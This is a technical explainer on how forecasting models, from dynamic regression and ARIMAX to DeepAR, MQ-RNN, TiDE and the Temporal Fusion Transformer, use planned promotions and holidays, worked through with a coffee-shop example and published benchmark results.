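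The regression coefficients should minimise the sum of squared $\varepsilon_t$. An ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared $\eta_t$ instead, which wastes information, and Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn that it usually makes irrelevant inputs look significant. A shop that uses t-statistics to decide which events to keep would therefore keep too many.

When the errors need differencing, the model differences every variable, including the indicator. The indicator for a three-day promotion becomes +1 on the opening day, −1 on the day after the promotion ends, and 0 on all other days. The coefficient is still the effect of a promotion day on sales.

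### ARIMAX and the meaning of β

Another way to combine events with the past is to put yesterday's sales directly into the regression. The simplest form of this model, called ARIMAX, is

$$y_t = c + \beta x_t + \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

An ARMAX model, which includes past sales as a predictor, looks similar to a regression with ARMA errors, but its $\beta$ has a different meaning. A promotion today raises today's sales by $\beta$. Because today's sales enter tomorrow's equation with coefficient $\phi$, tomorrow's sales rise by $\phi\beta$ even if the promotion is over. Hyndman (2010), in *The ARIMAX model muddle*, therefore prefers regression with ARMA errors, where $\beta$ keeps its usual meaning.

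A line of algebra shows the exact difference. Dynamic regression implies $\eta_{t-1} = y_{t-1} - \beta_0 - \beta x_{t-1}$, and substituting this into its error equation gives

$$y_t = (1-\phi)\beta_0 + \beta x_t - \phi\beta x_{t-1} + \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

This is ARIMAX with one additional term, $-\phi\beta x_{t-1}$, which cancels the part of yesterday's sales that came from yesterday's promotion. With $\beta = 40$ and $\phi = 0.5$ in both models, a three-day promotion has these effects:

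| Day | Dynamic regression | ARIMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, day 1 | +40 | +40 |
| Promotion, day 2 | +40 | +60 |
| Promotion, day 3 | +40 | +70 |
| First day after | 0 | +35 |
| Second day after | 0 | +17.5 |

Hyndman judges that the two models forecast about equally well. Each model gets its own coefficients when fitted to data, which narrows the gaps shown in the table. But ARIMAX has a drawback for promotions. With a positive $\phi$, it predicts that sales stay above normal after each promotion, when customers who have stocked up may be buying less than usual. The analyst can correct this by adding columns for the days after each promotion.

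Software labels do not reliably indicate which model a program fits. For example, the ARIMA function in fable, an R forecasting package, fits a regression with ARIMA errors when the user supplies covariates, according to its manual, *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*. A Utrecht University guide, MATILDA's *Dynamic regression*, recommends checking how software combines inputs with dynamics before interpreting the coefficients.

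### Transfer functions and intervention analysis

In ARIMAX, a single constant, $\phi$, controls both how fast random disturbances fade and how fast the effect of an event fades. There is no reason for the two to be equal. A transfer function model gives the event its own dynamics and leaves the noise to a separate ARIMA process. In the simplest version,

$$y_t = \beta_0 + f_t + \eta_t, \qquad f_t = \delta f_{t-1} + \omega x_t,$$

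where $f_t$ is the event's effect on day $t$, $\omega$ is the immediate effect and $\delta$ is the fraction that survives to the next day. Suppose a newspaper praises the shop's coffee on one day, with $\omega = 40$ and $\delta = 0.5$. On the day of the article, $f_t = 0.5 \times 0 + 40 = 40$. The next day the article is over, so $x_t = 0$ and the effect is 0.5 × 40 = 20. The day after that it is 10, then 5. The total is 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80 extra packets, half of them after the first day.

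Box and Tiao set out this method for measuring the effect of a dated event in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975). One of their applications was ozone pollution in Los Angeles, before and after a new freeway opened and a rule changed the composition of petrol. The analyst first chooses the shape of the input. A pulse is 1 on a single date and 0 otherwise, like the newspaper article. A step is 0 before the date and 1 from then on, like the permanent closure of a rival shop. The analyst then chooses how the effect unfolds:

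| Input | δ | Effect on successive days |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pulse | 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 |
| Step | 0 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| Step | 0.5 | 40, 60, 70, 75 |

With a step and $\delta = 0.5$, the effect climbs towards 80 as customers gradually change their habits. An effect can also reverse. For example, in SAS's *Using Predictor Variables*, severe weather cuts production in one period and raises it in the next as producers catch up. A decay formula with a positive $\delta$ cannot change sign, so the model needs a separate coefficient for the second period.

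Marketing researchers adopted the method early. *Assessing the Impact of Market Disturbances Using Intervention Analysis* used it to estimate how the American Dental Association's endorsement of Crest toothpaste affected the market shares of Crest and Colgate, with data from 1958 to 1963. An endorsement like this happens once, so the estimate can't be used to predict another. Including it as a step still helps a forecast, because the model can use the older data to estimate seasonal patterns and start the forecast from the new level.

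When the input varies in size, the analyst can estimate a coefficient for each delay. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos used 40 months of data to model how an American insurance company's monthly quotations depended on its television advertising. They compared models with delays of up to three months using the AICc, a criterion that penalises extra coefficients and for which lower scores are better. The model with only the current month scored 68.5, and those with delays of up to one, two and three months scored 60.0, 62.8 and 65.5. In the chosen model, with one month of delay, an extra unit of advertising raises quotations by 1.256 in the same month and 0.162 in the next, or 1.418 in total. If the company plans to spend 8 units every month, advertising contributes 8 × 1.418 = 11.3 to the forecast from the second month on. The first month's contribution also depends on the last month's actual spending,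 which is already known.

### Prophet's holiday term

Prophet, a forecasting program that Facebook released in 2017, makes holidays a standard component. Bytepawn's *Timeseries forecasting with Prophet* gives its basic equation as

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where $g$ is a trend that can bend, $s$ is the seasonal pattern and $h$ is the effect of holidays. The user supplies a table of event names and dates, past and future, or loads a country's public holidays with one command. The table may also give a window around each date. Prophet then creates a separate indicator for every day in the window, so a holiday with two days before it and one after gets four coefficients. A promotion can go into the same table, although its discount depth has to enter as an additional regressor.

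In *Forecasting at Scale* (2018), Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham, who developed Prophet, give each holiday coefficient a normal prior centred on zero. The prior provides the regularisation that Kolassa recommends for weak signals, and it has the most effect on estimates based on few past events. However, Prophet's default setting is so loose that the prior has almost no effect, so a user with only three Christmases on record has to tighten it.

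Prophet's basic model treats $\varepsilon(t)$ as independent noise. If sales have been 20 packets above expectation all week, dynamic regression would carry some of that surplus into its forecast, but Prophet would not unless its trend absorbed it. This may partly explain why Prophet did worse than two standard methods on Australian cement production in R4DS's *Prophet model*, with a MASE of 1.47 against 1.27 for ARIMA and 1.30 for exponential smoothing. The test included no events, so it doesn't measure how well the holiday term works.

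### Gradient-boosted trees

A regression tree splits days into groups using questions such as whether the price is below €4.50, and forecasts one value for each group. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The forecast is the sum of the trees' outputs. LightGBM, the boosting library used in the winning entry in the M5 competition, is a common choice in retail.

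Trees have no built-in notion of time, so the analyst writes the past and the future into one table. If the origin is Sunday 8 March 2026, three of the coffee rows might be:

| Day | Sales 14 days earlier | Days to Easter | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 February | 97 | 59 | €4.00 | 142 |
| Thursday 5 March | 99 | 31 | €5.00 | 103 |
| Thursday 19 March | 103 | 17 | €4.00 | to forecast |

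A real table would also have columns for the weekday, the product and recent average sales, and would combine rows from many products. Darts builds such tables for LightGBM and the similar libraries XGBoost and CatBoost, and lets the user choose which lags of the target and of each covariate to include.

Sales from seven days earlier can be a useful input, but some of these values are not yet known at the forecast origin. For 19 March, the seven-day lag is sales on 12 March, which is after the origin. Filling in that value from the archive during a backtest causes leakage. The analyst can use only lags of at least fourteen days, as in the table, train a separate model for each day of the horizon, or use the model's own forecasts in place of the missing sales. The price and countdown columns do not have this problem because the shop knows their future values on the origin date.

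Trees find combinations of inputs without the analyst specifying them. If discounts work better on Saturdays, a tree can split on price and then on weekday, whereas a linear regression needs an added column for that combination. Trees also need no assumption about the shape of a countdown's effect, since they can split the countdown at any day. However, each split divides the past promotions into smaller groups, so a tree that separates Saturday discounts from Thursday ones has fewer examples of each.

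Trees also cannot extrapolate. Suppose a shop's sales averaged 100 at €5 and 140 at €4, and it now plans to charge €3. A tree splits these prices at €4.50, so it groups €3 with €4 and forecasts 140. Adding trees does not help, because boosting can place thresholds only between prices in the training data, so no tree can separate €3 from €4. The linear model forecasts 180 and the constant-elasticity model 216. Both forecasts may be wrong, but they do change with the lower price.

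The same limit affects growth, because a tree trained on raw sales cannot follow a trend far above the highest level on record. A common remedy is to train on the ratio of sales to their recent average, so that the trees predict only departures from that average. For prices, a discount column lets the trees use rows from other products. No coffee row has a price of €3, but the chain may have sold tea or biscuits at 40% off. Another remedy is to fit a linear price response first and train the trees on the remaining errors. LightGBM also has an option to fit a linear equation within each group, which allows forecasts to keep changing below the lowest past price.

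## Sequence-to-sequence networks that read the future inputs

A sequence-to-sequence network learns its own summary of the past from the raw series, whereas with gradient-boosted trees the analyst decides which past sales go into the table. The network's encoder reads the record up to the forecast origin and compresses it into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which its decoder turns into forecasts for the horizon. Researchers first used this design for machine translation. For the coffee shop, the input is three years of daily records and the output is fourteen daily forecasts. The decoder also receives the next fourteen rows of the promotion calendar, and how it can use them depends on whether it produces the forecasts one at a time or all at once.

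### Iterated and direct forecasting

An iterated, or recursive, forecaster uses a single model that predicts the next day. To cover fourteen days, the shop runs it fourteen times, entering each forecast as if it were a recorded sale before the next run. A direct forecaster predicts every day of the horizon from the information available at the origin, without using its own forecasts as inputs.

On every run, the iterated forecaster needs the same inputs it had in training. Suppose its inputs are yesterday's sales, yesterday's customer count and today's price. To predict the second Thursday, it needs Wednesday's customer count, which the shop does not have on Sunday evening. The shop must either forecast the customer count or leave it out. A direct forecaster can use the counts up to Sunday because it predicts each day without first predicting the days before it.

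Iteration also compounds mistakes. Suppose that any surplus over normal sales shrinks by 10% a day, but the model has estimated 5%. After a Sunday with 20 packets more than usual, the forecast for Monday is 1 packet too high. The model applies the wrong rate again each day, so the forecast is 4.4 packets too high by the following Sunday and 5.2 by the end of the horizon. A direct model estimates the fourteen-day carry-over from pairs of days fourteen days apart, so an error in the one-day rate can't compound. However, it must estimate fourteen relationships instead of one.

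Forecasters often summarise this trade-off by saying that iterated forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts more variance. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that this is not a general rule. In a linear model with two lags, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$, running the model twice gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_t + b_1 b_2\,y_{t-1}.$$

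Every pair of two-step coefficients comes from some choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$, so the iterated model can represent every forecast that the direct one can. For nonlinear models, either method may have the smaller bias. On the public ETTm1 dataset, very small networks forecasting two steps ahead had lower error with iteration but varied more between training runs. Errors have little room to accumulate over two steps, so this test is weak evidence about forecasts a fortnight ahead.

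### DeepAR, an iterated network

DeepAR is an iterated network from Amazon, which Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, trained jointly on many related series. It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a series one step at a time and updates its hidden state at each step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\; y_{t-1},\; x_t),$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the previous day's sales and $x_t$ holds the covariates for day $t$. The same LSTM, with the same weights, serves as encoder and decoder. Up to the origin, $y_{t-1}$ is a recorded value. After it, $y_{t-1}$ is a random draw from the network's own forecast.

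For each day, the network outputs a probability distribution. For counts such as packets of coffee, it outputs the mean and shape of a negative binomial distribution. On Sunday evening, the program draws a value from Monday's distribution, say 96 packets, and enters it as Monday's sales. The network then outputs a distribution for Tuesday, and so on. Fourteen draws make one possible sales path for the fortnight, and Salinas and colleagues generated 200 such paths. The 0.9 quantile for a given day is the value that 90% of the paths don't exceed.

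DeepAR requires every covariate to have a value on every day of the horizon, so it can use the price and promotion columns but not the customer count. The hidden state for a given day depends only on covariates up to that day, so later events don't affect that day's forecast unless the analyst adds a column, such as a countdown, that signals them in advance.

The sample paths are useful when the shop places one order for the whole fortnight. Suppose daily sales vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The fourteen daily 0.9 quantiles add up to 1,579 packets, but the 0.9 quantile of the total is only 1,448, because fourteen unusually good days in a row are very unlikely. The shop can instead sum each path and take the 0.9 quantile of those sums. To test whether the links between weeks mattered, Salinas and colleagues shuffled each week's draws across the sample paths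 for Amazon sales. For nine-week totals, the shuffling made the forecasts less well calibrated and raised the 0.9 quantile loss by 10%.

During training, the network receives the true previous value, but when forecasting it receives values sampled from its own predictions. This mismatch is a serious problem in text generation, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in forecasting, and a training method designed to reduce it brought no significant gain. On 534,884 weekly series of Amazon sales, DeepAR's average quantile loss was 15% below that of the strongest earlier method.

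### MQ-RNN, a direct network

Wen and colleagues, also at Amazon, built a direct network called MQ-RNN (multi-horizon quantile recurrent neural network). It forecasts in three steps.

An LSTM encoder first reads past sales, past promotions, past-only covariates such as the customer count, and static features repeated for each day. Its hidden state at the origin $T$ is $h_T$.

A global network then combines $h_T$ with the known-future covariates for the entire horizon. It is a feed-forward network (or multilayer perceptron), which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. With $z$ for the known-future covariates and a horizon of $H$ days, it computes

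$$(c_{T+1}, \dots, c_{T+H},\; c_a) = m_G(h_T,\; z_{T+1:T+H}).$$

Each $c_{T+k}$ is a context (a short list of numbers) for one day of the horizon, and $c_a$ is a context that all days share.

Finally, a local network, also feed-forward, takes the two contexts for a day together with that day's own row of the calendar and outputs the quantiles:

$$\big(\hat{y}^{(q_1)}_{T+k}, \dots, \hat{y}^{(q_Q)}_{T+k}\big) = m_L(c_{T+k},\; c_a,\; z_{T+k}).$$

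The local network produces the sharp event spikes. The coffee promotion covers days 11 to 13 of the horizon. On day 11, the price in $z_{T+k}$ drops by 20%, so the output can jump that day and fall back on day 14. The local network uses the same weights for every $k$, so a discount effect learned from promotions three days ahead also applies to one eleven days ahead. Wen and colleagues suggest leaving out the local network when there is no useful future information or when spikes are unwanted.

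If the local network had only $c_a$, its shared weights would make it give the same forecast for any two days with identical calendar rows. The day-specific contexts let it distinguish day 2 from day 9. The shared context holds information that matters equally on all days, and Wen and colleagues found that it made training more stable and forecasts smoother.

MQ-RNN does not use a recurrent decoder, partly because feeding quantiles back into a network is hard to justify. If the shop entered the 0.9 quantile as each day's sales, the network would be forecasting from a fortnight in which every day was exceptionally good. The drawback is that MQ-RNN's fourteen daily distributions don't capture how sales on different days are related, so they do not give the 0.9 quantile of the fortnight's total.

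### Anticipation

Anticipation is the effect of a coming event on the days before it. Suppose regular customers learn of the coffee promotion from a leaflet and wait to buy, so that sales on the Wednesday before it fall from 100 packets to 90. That Wednesday is day 10 of the horizon, and its calendar row shows the full price, like any other Wednesday's. A network that received only the sales history and this row would forecast 100.

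In MQ-RNN, the global network also receives the rows for days 11 to 13, so it can lower the context for day 10, and the local network can turn this into a forecast of 90. This works only if the global network receives all the future rows, since the rows up to day 10 don't show the promotion.

Hand-made columns can help here. *MQTransformer* (Eisenach, Patel and Madeka, 2020) reports that forecasters of the MQ-RNN type received the distance to holidays and promotions as explicit inputs. The paper also points out that promotions and holidays are rare, and that the encoder has to store all the information the network will need about past ones in a single hidden state. Attention models avoid this by looking up individual past days directly.

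### Training from every past origin

The usual way to train such a network is to cut each series at a random past day, encode everything before the cut, and score the forecast for the days after it. Wen and colleagues instead used a scheme they call forking-sequences, in which the LSTM reads the whole series once and the same decoder makes a forecast from each day. Training adjusts the weights using the errors from all these forecasts together.

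In three years of coffee sales, or 1,096 days, 1,082 origins are followed by a full fortnight. Another 13 are followed by only part of one, and the scheme ignores the errors for the missing days. Later sales do not leak into training, because the LSTM's hidden state on any day depends only on what came before. The training also includes each past promotion at every distance from one to fourteen days ahead. But it adds no new promotions, so the number of events still limits how well the network can estimate their effect.

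Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025) proved in *Forking-Sequences* that the random variation in each training update is inversely proportional to the number of origins if the errors are correlated only over short distances. They trained one forecaster with five kinds of encoder on 16 public datasets, once with forking-sequences and once with separate windows. Forking reduced the median error by 49% with an LSTM encoder, 46% with a simpler recurrent network, 29% with a convolutional network (which applies short sliding filters to the series), 25% with a transformer and 6% with a state-space model.

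The largest of these gains are partly due to how badly the recurrent networks did with separate windows. On hourly data from the M4 forecasting competition, forking cut the LSTM's error from 0.58 to 0.32, but a standard ARIMA model's error was 0.03. Across all datasets, the two recurrent encoders were still less accurate than the statistical baselines. The convolutional encoder is better evidence for forking, since its error on the M4 hourly data fell from 0.16 to 0.03 and it was more accurate than the baselines overall. The study used only the target's past to make forecasts, so it doesn't show whether forking helps a network learn the effects of events.

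### The 2017 experiments and their successors

Wen and colleagues tested MQ-RNN on weekly demand for about 60,000 products on Amazon's US site. They trained on data from before 2016 and issued forecasts for 1 to 52 weeks ahead in each week of 2016. The inputs included past demand, past and planned promotions, and catalogue information. MQ-RNN was more accurate at every horizon than variants that each changed one part of its design. The variant that predicted a log-normal distribution instead of quantiles had 80% intervals almost twice as wide. Wen and colleagues had expected an iterated variant to do worse at long horizons because errors accumulate. It didn't, although its forecasts were usually flat. Every variant kept the planned promotions, so the experiment compares ways of using them but doesn't measure how much they improve the forecasts.

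They also applied MQ-RNN to two tasks from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014. Both required 99 percentiles for every hour, and the score was the average quantile loss over twelve forecast dates.

| Task | Horizon | Known-future inputs | MQ-RNN | Competition winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 24 hours | Load forecasts, calendar | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Electricity load | 744 hours | Calendar | 7.43 | 7.45 |

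MQ-RNN would have won both tasks, by 3.3% on price and 0.3% on load. Wen and colleagues did little tuning, but they worked after the competition, when the outcomes were public. A margin of 0.3% over twelve dates is also too small to show which method is better. The competitors had the load forecasts too, so the larger margin on price doesn't measure how much those forecasts help.

In the same paper, a version with a convolutional encoder, MQ-CNN, was more accurate than MQ-RNN on Amazon's data. MQTransformer, which uses attention, later proved more accurate than MQ-CNN. *MQRetNN* (Yang, Eisenach and Madeka, 2022) still built on MQ-CNN because MQTransformer needed too much memory. It improved accuracy by about 1% on 2 million products by letting each product's forecast use the encoded histories of others. *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* (Wolff, Olivares and colleagues, 2024) compared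 MQ-CNN and MQTransformer with a newer Amazon model, SPADE, on hundreds of millions of series, using 2023 as the test year. For median forecasts, MQ-CNN's loss was 18% higher than MQTransformer's, and SPADE's was 1% lower.

Wolff and colleagues also found a problem in the older networks that they call carry-over. Just after a promotion, the most recent sales in the encoder's input are unusually high, so the forecast for the following ordinary days stays too high. Dynamic regression avoids this by subtracting the estimated effect of the promotion from past sales. Before the encoder reads past sales, SPADE replaces those on promotion days with the last ordinary value, and it forecasts the peaks separately. For the series that events affected most, SPADE's loss in the period after events was 25% below MQ-CNN's and 30% below MQTransformer's. During events, the three models' losses were within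 about 3% of one another.

### N-BEATSx

Forecasting networks can also use only feed-forward layers, with no recurrent encoder. N-BEATS, which in its standard form accepts only the target's past values, passes recent values through a chain of feed-forward blocks. Each block outputs a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of its input that it has explained. The network subtracts this reconstruction from the block's input, passes the remainder to the next block, and sums the partial forecasts to produce the final one.

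Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables*, extended it to N-BEATSx by adding blocks for covariates. In the version designed for interpretability, such a block contributes

$$\hat{y}^{\text{exog}}_{T+k} = \sum_i \theta_i\, z_{i,T+k},$$

where $z_{i,T+k}$ is the value of covariate $i$ on step $k$ of the horizon. This looks like the event part of a dynamic regression, but the network recomputes the coefficients $\theta_i$ at each origin from the recent data. A discount could thus add 40 packets in one month and 55 in another. A more flexible version first passes the covariates through a convolutional network and applies the coefficients to its output.

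Olivares and colleagues forecast the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in five markets over two test years. The known-future inputs were day-ahead forecasts of demand and, in most markets, of generation. The table gives the mean absolute error in euros per megawatt-hour, or in dollars for PJM in the United States. The N-BEATSx figures are for the flexible version.

| Market | N-BEATS, without covariates | Lasso regression, with covariates | N-BEATSx, with covariates | Reduction from N-BEATS to N-BEATSx |
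|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 2.08 | 1.74 | 1.58 | 24% |
| PJM | 3.49 | 3.01 | 2.91 | 17% |
| Belgium | 6.84 | 6.14 | 5.95 | 13% |
| France | 4.74 | 3.98 | 3.81 | 20% |
| Germany | 5.31 | 3.61 | 3.31 | 38% |

In every market, a lasso regression (a linear model that shrinks weak coefficients to zero) beat N-BEATS when only the regression had the covariates. For these prices, the inputs mattered more than the sophistication of the network. N-BEATSx improved on N-BEATS most in Germany, where the inputs included forecasts of wind and solar output. Past prices probably contain little information about tomorrow's wind. N-BEATSx also has extra components, so the covariates may not account for all of the improvement. As a check, adding the covariates to a simple autoregression reduced its error by 24% in Germany but by almost nothing in Belgium, from 7.20 to 7.19.

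### TiDE

TiDE (time-series dense encoder), a network from Google, is structured much like MQ-RNN but uses feed-forward layers throughout. It first compresses each day's covariates into a few numbers. Its encoder takes the past sales, the compressed covariates for all past and future days, and the static features as one long list. The decoder turns the encoder's output into a vector for each day of the horizon, similar to MQ-RNN's day-specific contexts. A small final network, the temporal decoder, then combines each day's vector with that day's own covariates, as MQ-RNN's local network does. *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE* calls this last connection a "highway" from a day's covariates to its forecast. Because the encoder receives the covariates for all future days, TiDE can also represent anticipation.

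The paper tests TiDE on more than 30,000 series of shop sales from the M5 competition. The score is the competition's scaled error, averaged over three training runs, and lower is better.

| Model | Covariates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TiDE | All | 0.611 |
| TiDE | Date only | 0.637 |
| DeepAR | All | 0.789 |
| PatchTST | None | 0.976 |

The large gap between TiDE and PatchTST mixes the effect of the covariates with that of a different network. The two TiDE rows give a cleaner comparison, and there the error fell by only 4%. Both versions had the weekday and other date features, so this 4% measures what the remaining covariates add. These include event types, the days on which food-assistance benefits could be spent in each state, and static features such as the product category. The paper does not list prices among the inputs.

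A second test in the paper isolates the effect of the temporal decoder. It adds artificial events to a dataset of electricity consumption, some of which roughly triple consumption for 24 hours, along with noisy covariates that signal them. After one pass through the training data, the version with a temporal decoder forecast slightly better during the events and clearly better just after them. Without the decoder, errors appeared after the events, much like the carry-over in MQ-CNN. The paper shows this only in example plots from this early stage, so it is evidence that the direct connection speeds up learning, but a fully trained network might not need it.

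## Transformer designs with separate paths for past and future inputs

MQ-RNN's encoder compresses the whole record into one hidden state, whereas a transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every past day and uses an operation called attention to retrieve the relevant ones when it makes a forecast. The designs below differ mainly in how they feed the calendar for the horizon into attention.

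### Attention

Attention computes a weighted average over past days. Each past day $j$ has a key $k_j$, a list of numbers that describes the day, and a value $v_j$, the information to pass on. The day to be forecast has a query $q$, which describes what to look for. The network learns how to compute all three from the inputs. The weight on day $j$ and the output are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j,$$

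where $d$ is the length of the lists and $q \cdot k_j$ is a score that is high when the query and the key match. The exponential step, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the shop is forecasting sales for a Thursday with a promotion, and its records cover only two earlier promotion days, with sales of 142 and 138 packets, and one ordinary day, with 100. If the scaled scores are 2, 2 and 0, the weights are 47%, 47% and 6%, and the weighted average is 137 packets. In a real network, the values are learned lists of numbers instead of sales figures, and later layers turn them into a forecast.

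The future calendar shapes the query. Without the planned price, the query for the second Thursday would look like the query for any other Thursday, and attention would average over ordinary days.

### One forecast with the Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which Lim and colleagues developed at Oxford and Google Cloud, is a direct forecaster that combines attention with an LSTM encoder and decoder. The coffee shop could give it the last 90 days of data and the next fourteen rows of the calendar.

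The network first converts every input value into a list of numbers of the same length, which is 240 in the retail version. It multiplies a numeric input, such as the price, by learned weights. For a categorical input, such as the weekday, it looks up the list learned for that category.

It then decides how much each input should count. TFT has separate selection networks for static inputs, past days and future days. The one for past days weighs sales, customer counts, prices and weekdays. The one for future days weighs only prices, weekdays and other columns that exist over the horizon, so the shop never has to invent future customer counts. For day $t$, the weights and the combined list are

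$$v_t = \text{Softmax}\big(\text{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\big), \qquad \tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}.$$

Here $\Xi_t$ is the lists for all the day's inputs joined end to end, $c_s$ summarises the static inputs, and $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$ is the list for input $j$ after further processing. If the scores for price, weekday and holiday are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network recomputes the weights for each day, so the price can count for more on a promotion day than on an ordinary one.

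GRN stands for gated residual network, a small block that TFT uses throughout. It processes its input $a$, and a context $c$ if there is one, and adds the result back to $a$ through a gate:

$$\text{GRN}(a, c) = \text{LayerNorm}\big(a + \text{GLU}(\eta)\big), \qquad \text{GLU}(\eta) = \sigma(W_4 \eta + b_4) \odot (W_5 \eta + b_5).$$

Two layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function between them, compute the list $\eta$ from $a$ and $c$. LayerNorm rescales the result, the $W$s and $b$s are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, $a$ passes through almost unchanged, apart from the rescaling, so the network can skip processing that a small or noisy dataset does not justify.

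Next, an LSTM encoder processes the combined lists for the 90 past days, and an LSTM decoder continues from its final state through the 14 future days. Unlike DeepAR's network, TFT's decoder needs no sales figures for those future days, only the calendar. Static inputs set the LSTM's starting state and adjust its output for each day. The LSTM also gives the network the order of the days, which attention alone does not capture.

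The attention layer then forms a query from each future day's list and averages over the past days. An ordinary transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own values, which makes their weights hard to interpret. TFT shares one set of values among them and averages the weights, so an analyst can see how much each past day contributed. In Lim and colleagues' tests, the weights peaked at daily intervals for electricity and traffic data and, less clearly, at weekly intervals for retail sales.

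After more gated blocks, a separate linear formula for each quantile predicts the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of sales for every day of the horizon. Training minimises the quantile loss summed over the three quantiles.

### How much of the plan each forecast uses

With the symbols used so far for past-only covariates ($x$), known-future covariates ($z$) and static covariates ($s$), the paper's first equation is

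$$\hat{y}^{(q)}_{T+\tau} = f_q\big(\tau,\; y_{T-k:T},\; x_{T-k:T},\; z_{T-k:T+\tau},\; s\big).$$

The forecast for step $\tau$ uses the known-future inputs only up to step $\tau$, because the LSTM decoder reads the calendar from front to back and a mask in the attention layer sets the weights on all later days to zero. Two calendars that differ only from day 11, when the coffee promotion starts, therefore give identical forecasts for the first ten days, including the Wednesday before the promotion.

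Lim and colleagues apply the mask to preserve the causal flow of information. Such a mask prevents leakage when a network's inputs include later sales, but TFT's inputs over the horizon contain no sales. The shop already knows Thursday's price on Sunday evening, so letting Wednesday's forecast use that price would not be leakage.

If customers wait for a promotion or stock up before a holiday, the analyst has to add information about the coming event to the earlier rows, for example with a countdown column. Christmas is an exception because its date is fixed, so the network can learn a rise on 23 December from the month and day of the month alone. It can't do this for Easter or irregular promotions, whose dates vary.

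Some networks use even less of the plan. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023) describes a transformer for weekly demand at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Its decoder computes each future week from the encoded past, the last observed demand and discount, and that week's covariates. This design deliberately keeps the forecast weeks independent of one another. A discount planned for week 3 can't change the forecasts for weeks 2 or 4, so the network doesn't account for customers who wait for the discount or stock up during it. The table applies the different designs to the coffee promotion.

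| Design | Calendar rows used for day 10 | Dip before the promotion | Dip after the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each period on its own (Zalando) | 10 | Needs an extra column | Needs an extra column |
| Up to the forecast day (TFT) | 1 to 10 | Needs an extra column | Network can learn it |
| Whole horizon (MQ-RNN, TiDE) | 1 to 14 | Network can learn it | Network can learn it |

A network that receives the whole promotion plan has to learn the shape of the dip from past promotions. If there are only a few, a countdown column may be easier to use, so access to more rows does not guarantee a better forecast.

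### Results on four datasets

Lim and colleagues tested TFT on hourly electricity use by 370 customers, hourly occupancy of San Francisco Bay Area freeways, daily sales at the Ecuadorian grocery chain Favorita, and the daily volatility of 31 stock indices. The forecast horizons were 24 hours for electricity and freeway occupancy, 30 days for sales, and five trading days for volatility. The table shows the error of the median (P50) forecast, measured as twice the quantile loss divided by the sum of the actual values. ConvTrans is an earlier transformer that, like DeepAR, forecasts one step at a time.

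| Dataset | Known-future inputs | DeepAR | ConvTrans | MQ-RNN | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hour, weekday, time index | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Traffic | Hour, weekday, time index | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.095 |
| Retail | Promotions, holidays, dates | 0.574 | 0.429 | 0.379 | 0.354 |
| Volatility | Dates, time index | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

On average, TFT's loss was 7% lower than the next best model's for the median (P50) and 9% lower for the 0.9 quantile (P90). All models had the same number of tuning runs on a given dataset. The largest gain, about 21%, was for P90 on electricity, where the future inputs are only the hour, the weekday and a running count of hours. All of these can be worked out from an unbroken record, so better use of planned events can't explain the gain. On the retail data, the only set with promotions, TFT's loss was 7% lower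 than MQ-RNN's for P50 and 3% lower for P90.

The gaps between TFT and both DeepAR and ConvTrans on the retail and volatility data are harder to interpret. DeepAR and ConvTrans need a value for every input on every future day, but these datasets include inputs known only for the past, such as the number of transactions in each shop. Lim and colleagues filled the missing future values with the last available one. For the coffee shop, this would mean entering Sunday's customer count for all fourteen days, including a busy promotion Saturday. DeepAR's retail loss was 62% higher than TFT's, but that difference combines the effects of the architecture and the filled-in values. MQ-RNN did not need those values, so comparing TFT with it is fairer. None of the tests ran TFT without its future inputs, so they don't measure how much those inputs improve its forecasts.

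Lim and colleagues tested each component by replacing it with something simpler and retraining the network. Replacing the LSTM layer or the attention weights raised the P90 loss by more than 6% on average, and by more than 20% on some datasets. The loss rose by about 4% when the selection weights were fixed so that they no longer varied from day to day, by nearly 3% without the static encoders, and by 1.9% without the gates. On the electricity dataset, the P50 loss was lower without the LSTM, possibly because the daily pattern is so regular that attention to the same hour on previous days is enough. The reduced networks kept the settings chosen for the full one, which may exaggerate the value of each component.

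### What the selection weights measure

The selection weights show which inputs the network relies on. For the retail data, Lim and colleagues collected the weights over the whole test set. The table gives the median weight of each input over the future days.

| Future input | Median weight |
|---|---|
| National holiday | 0.220 |
| Promotion | 0.170 |
| Month | 0.155 |
| Local holiday | 0.151 |
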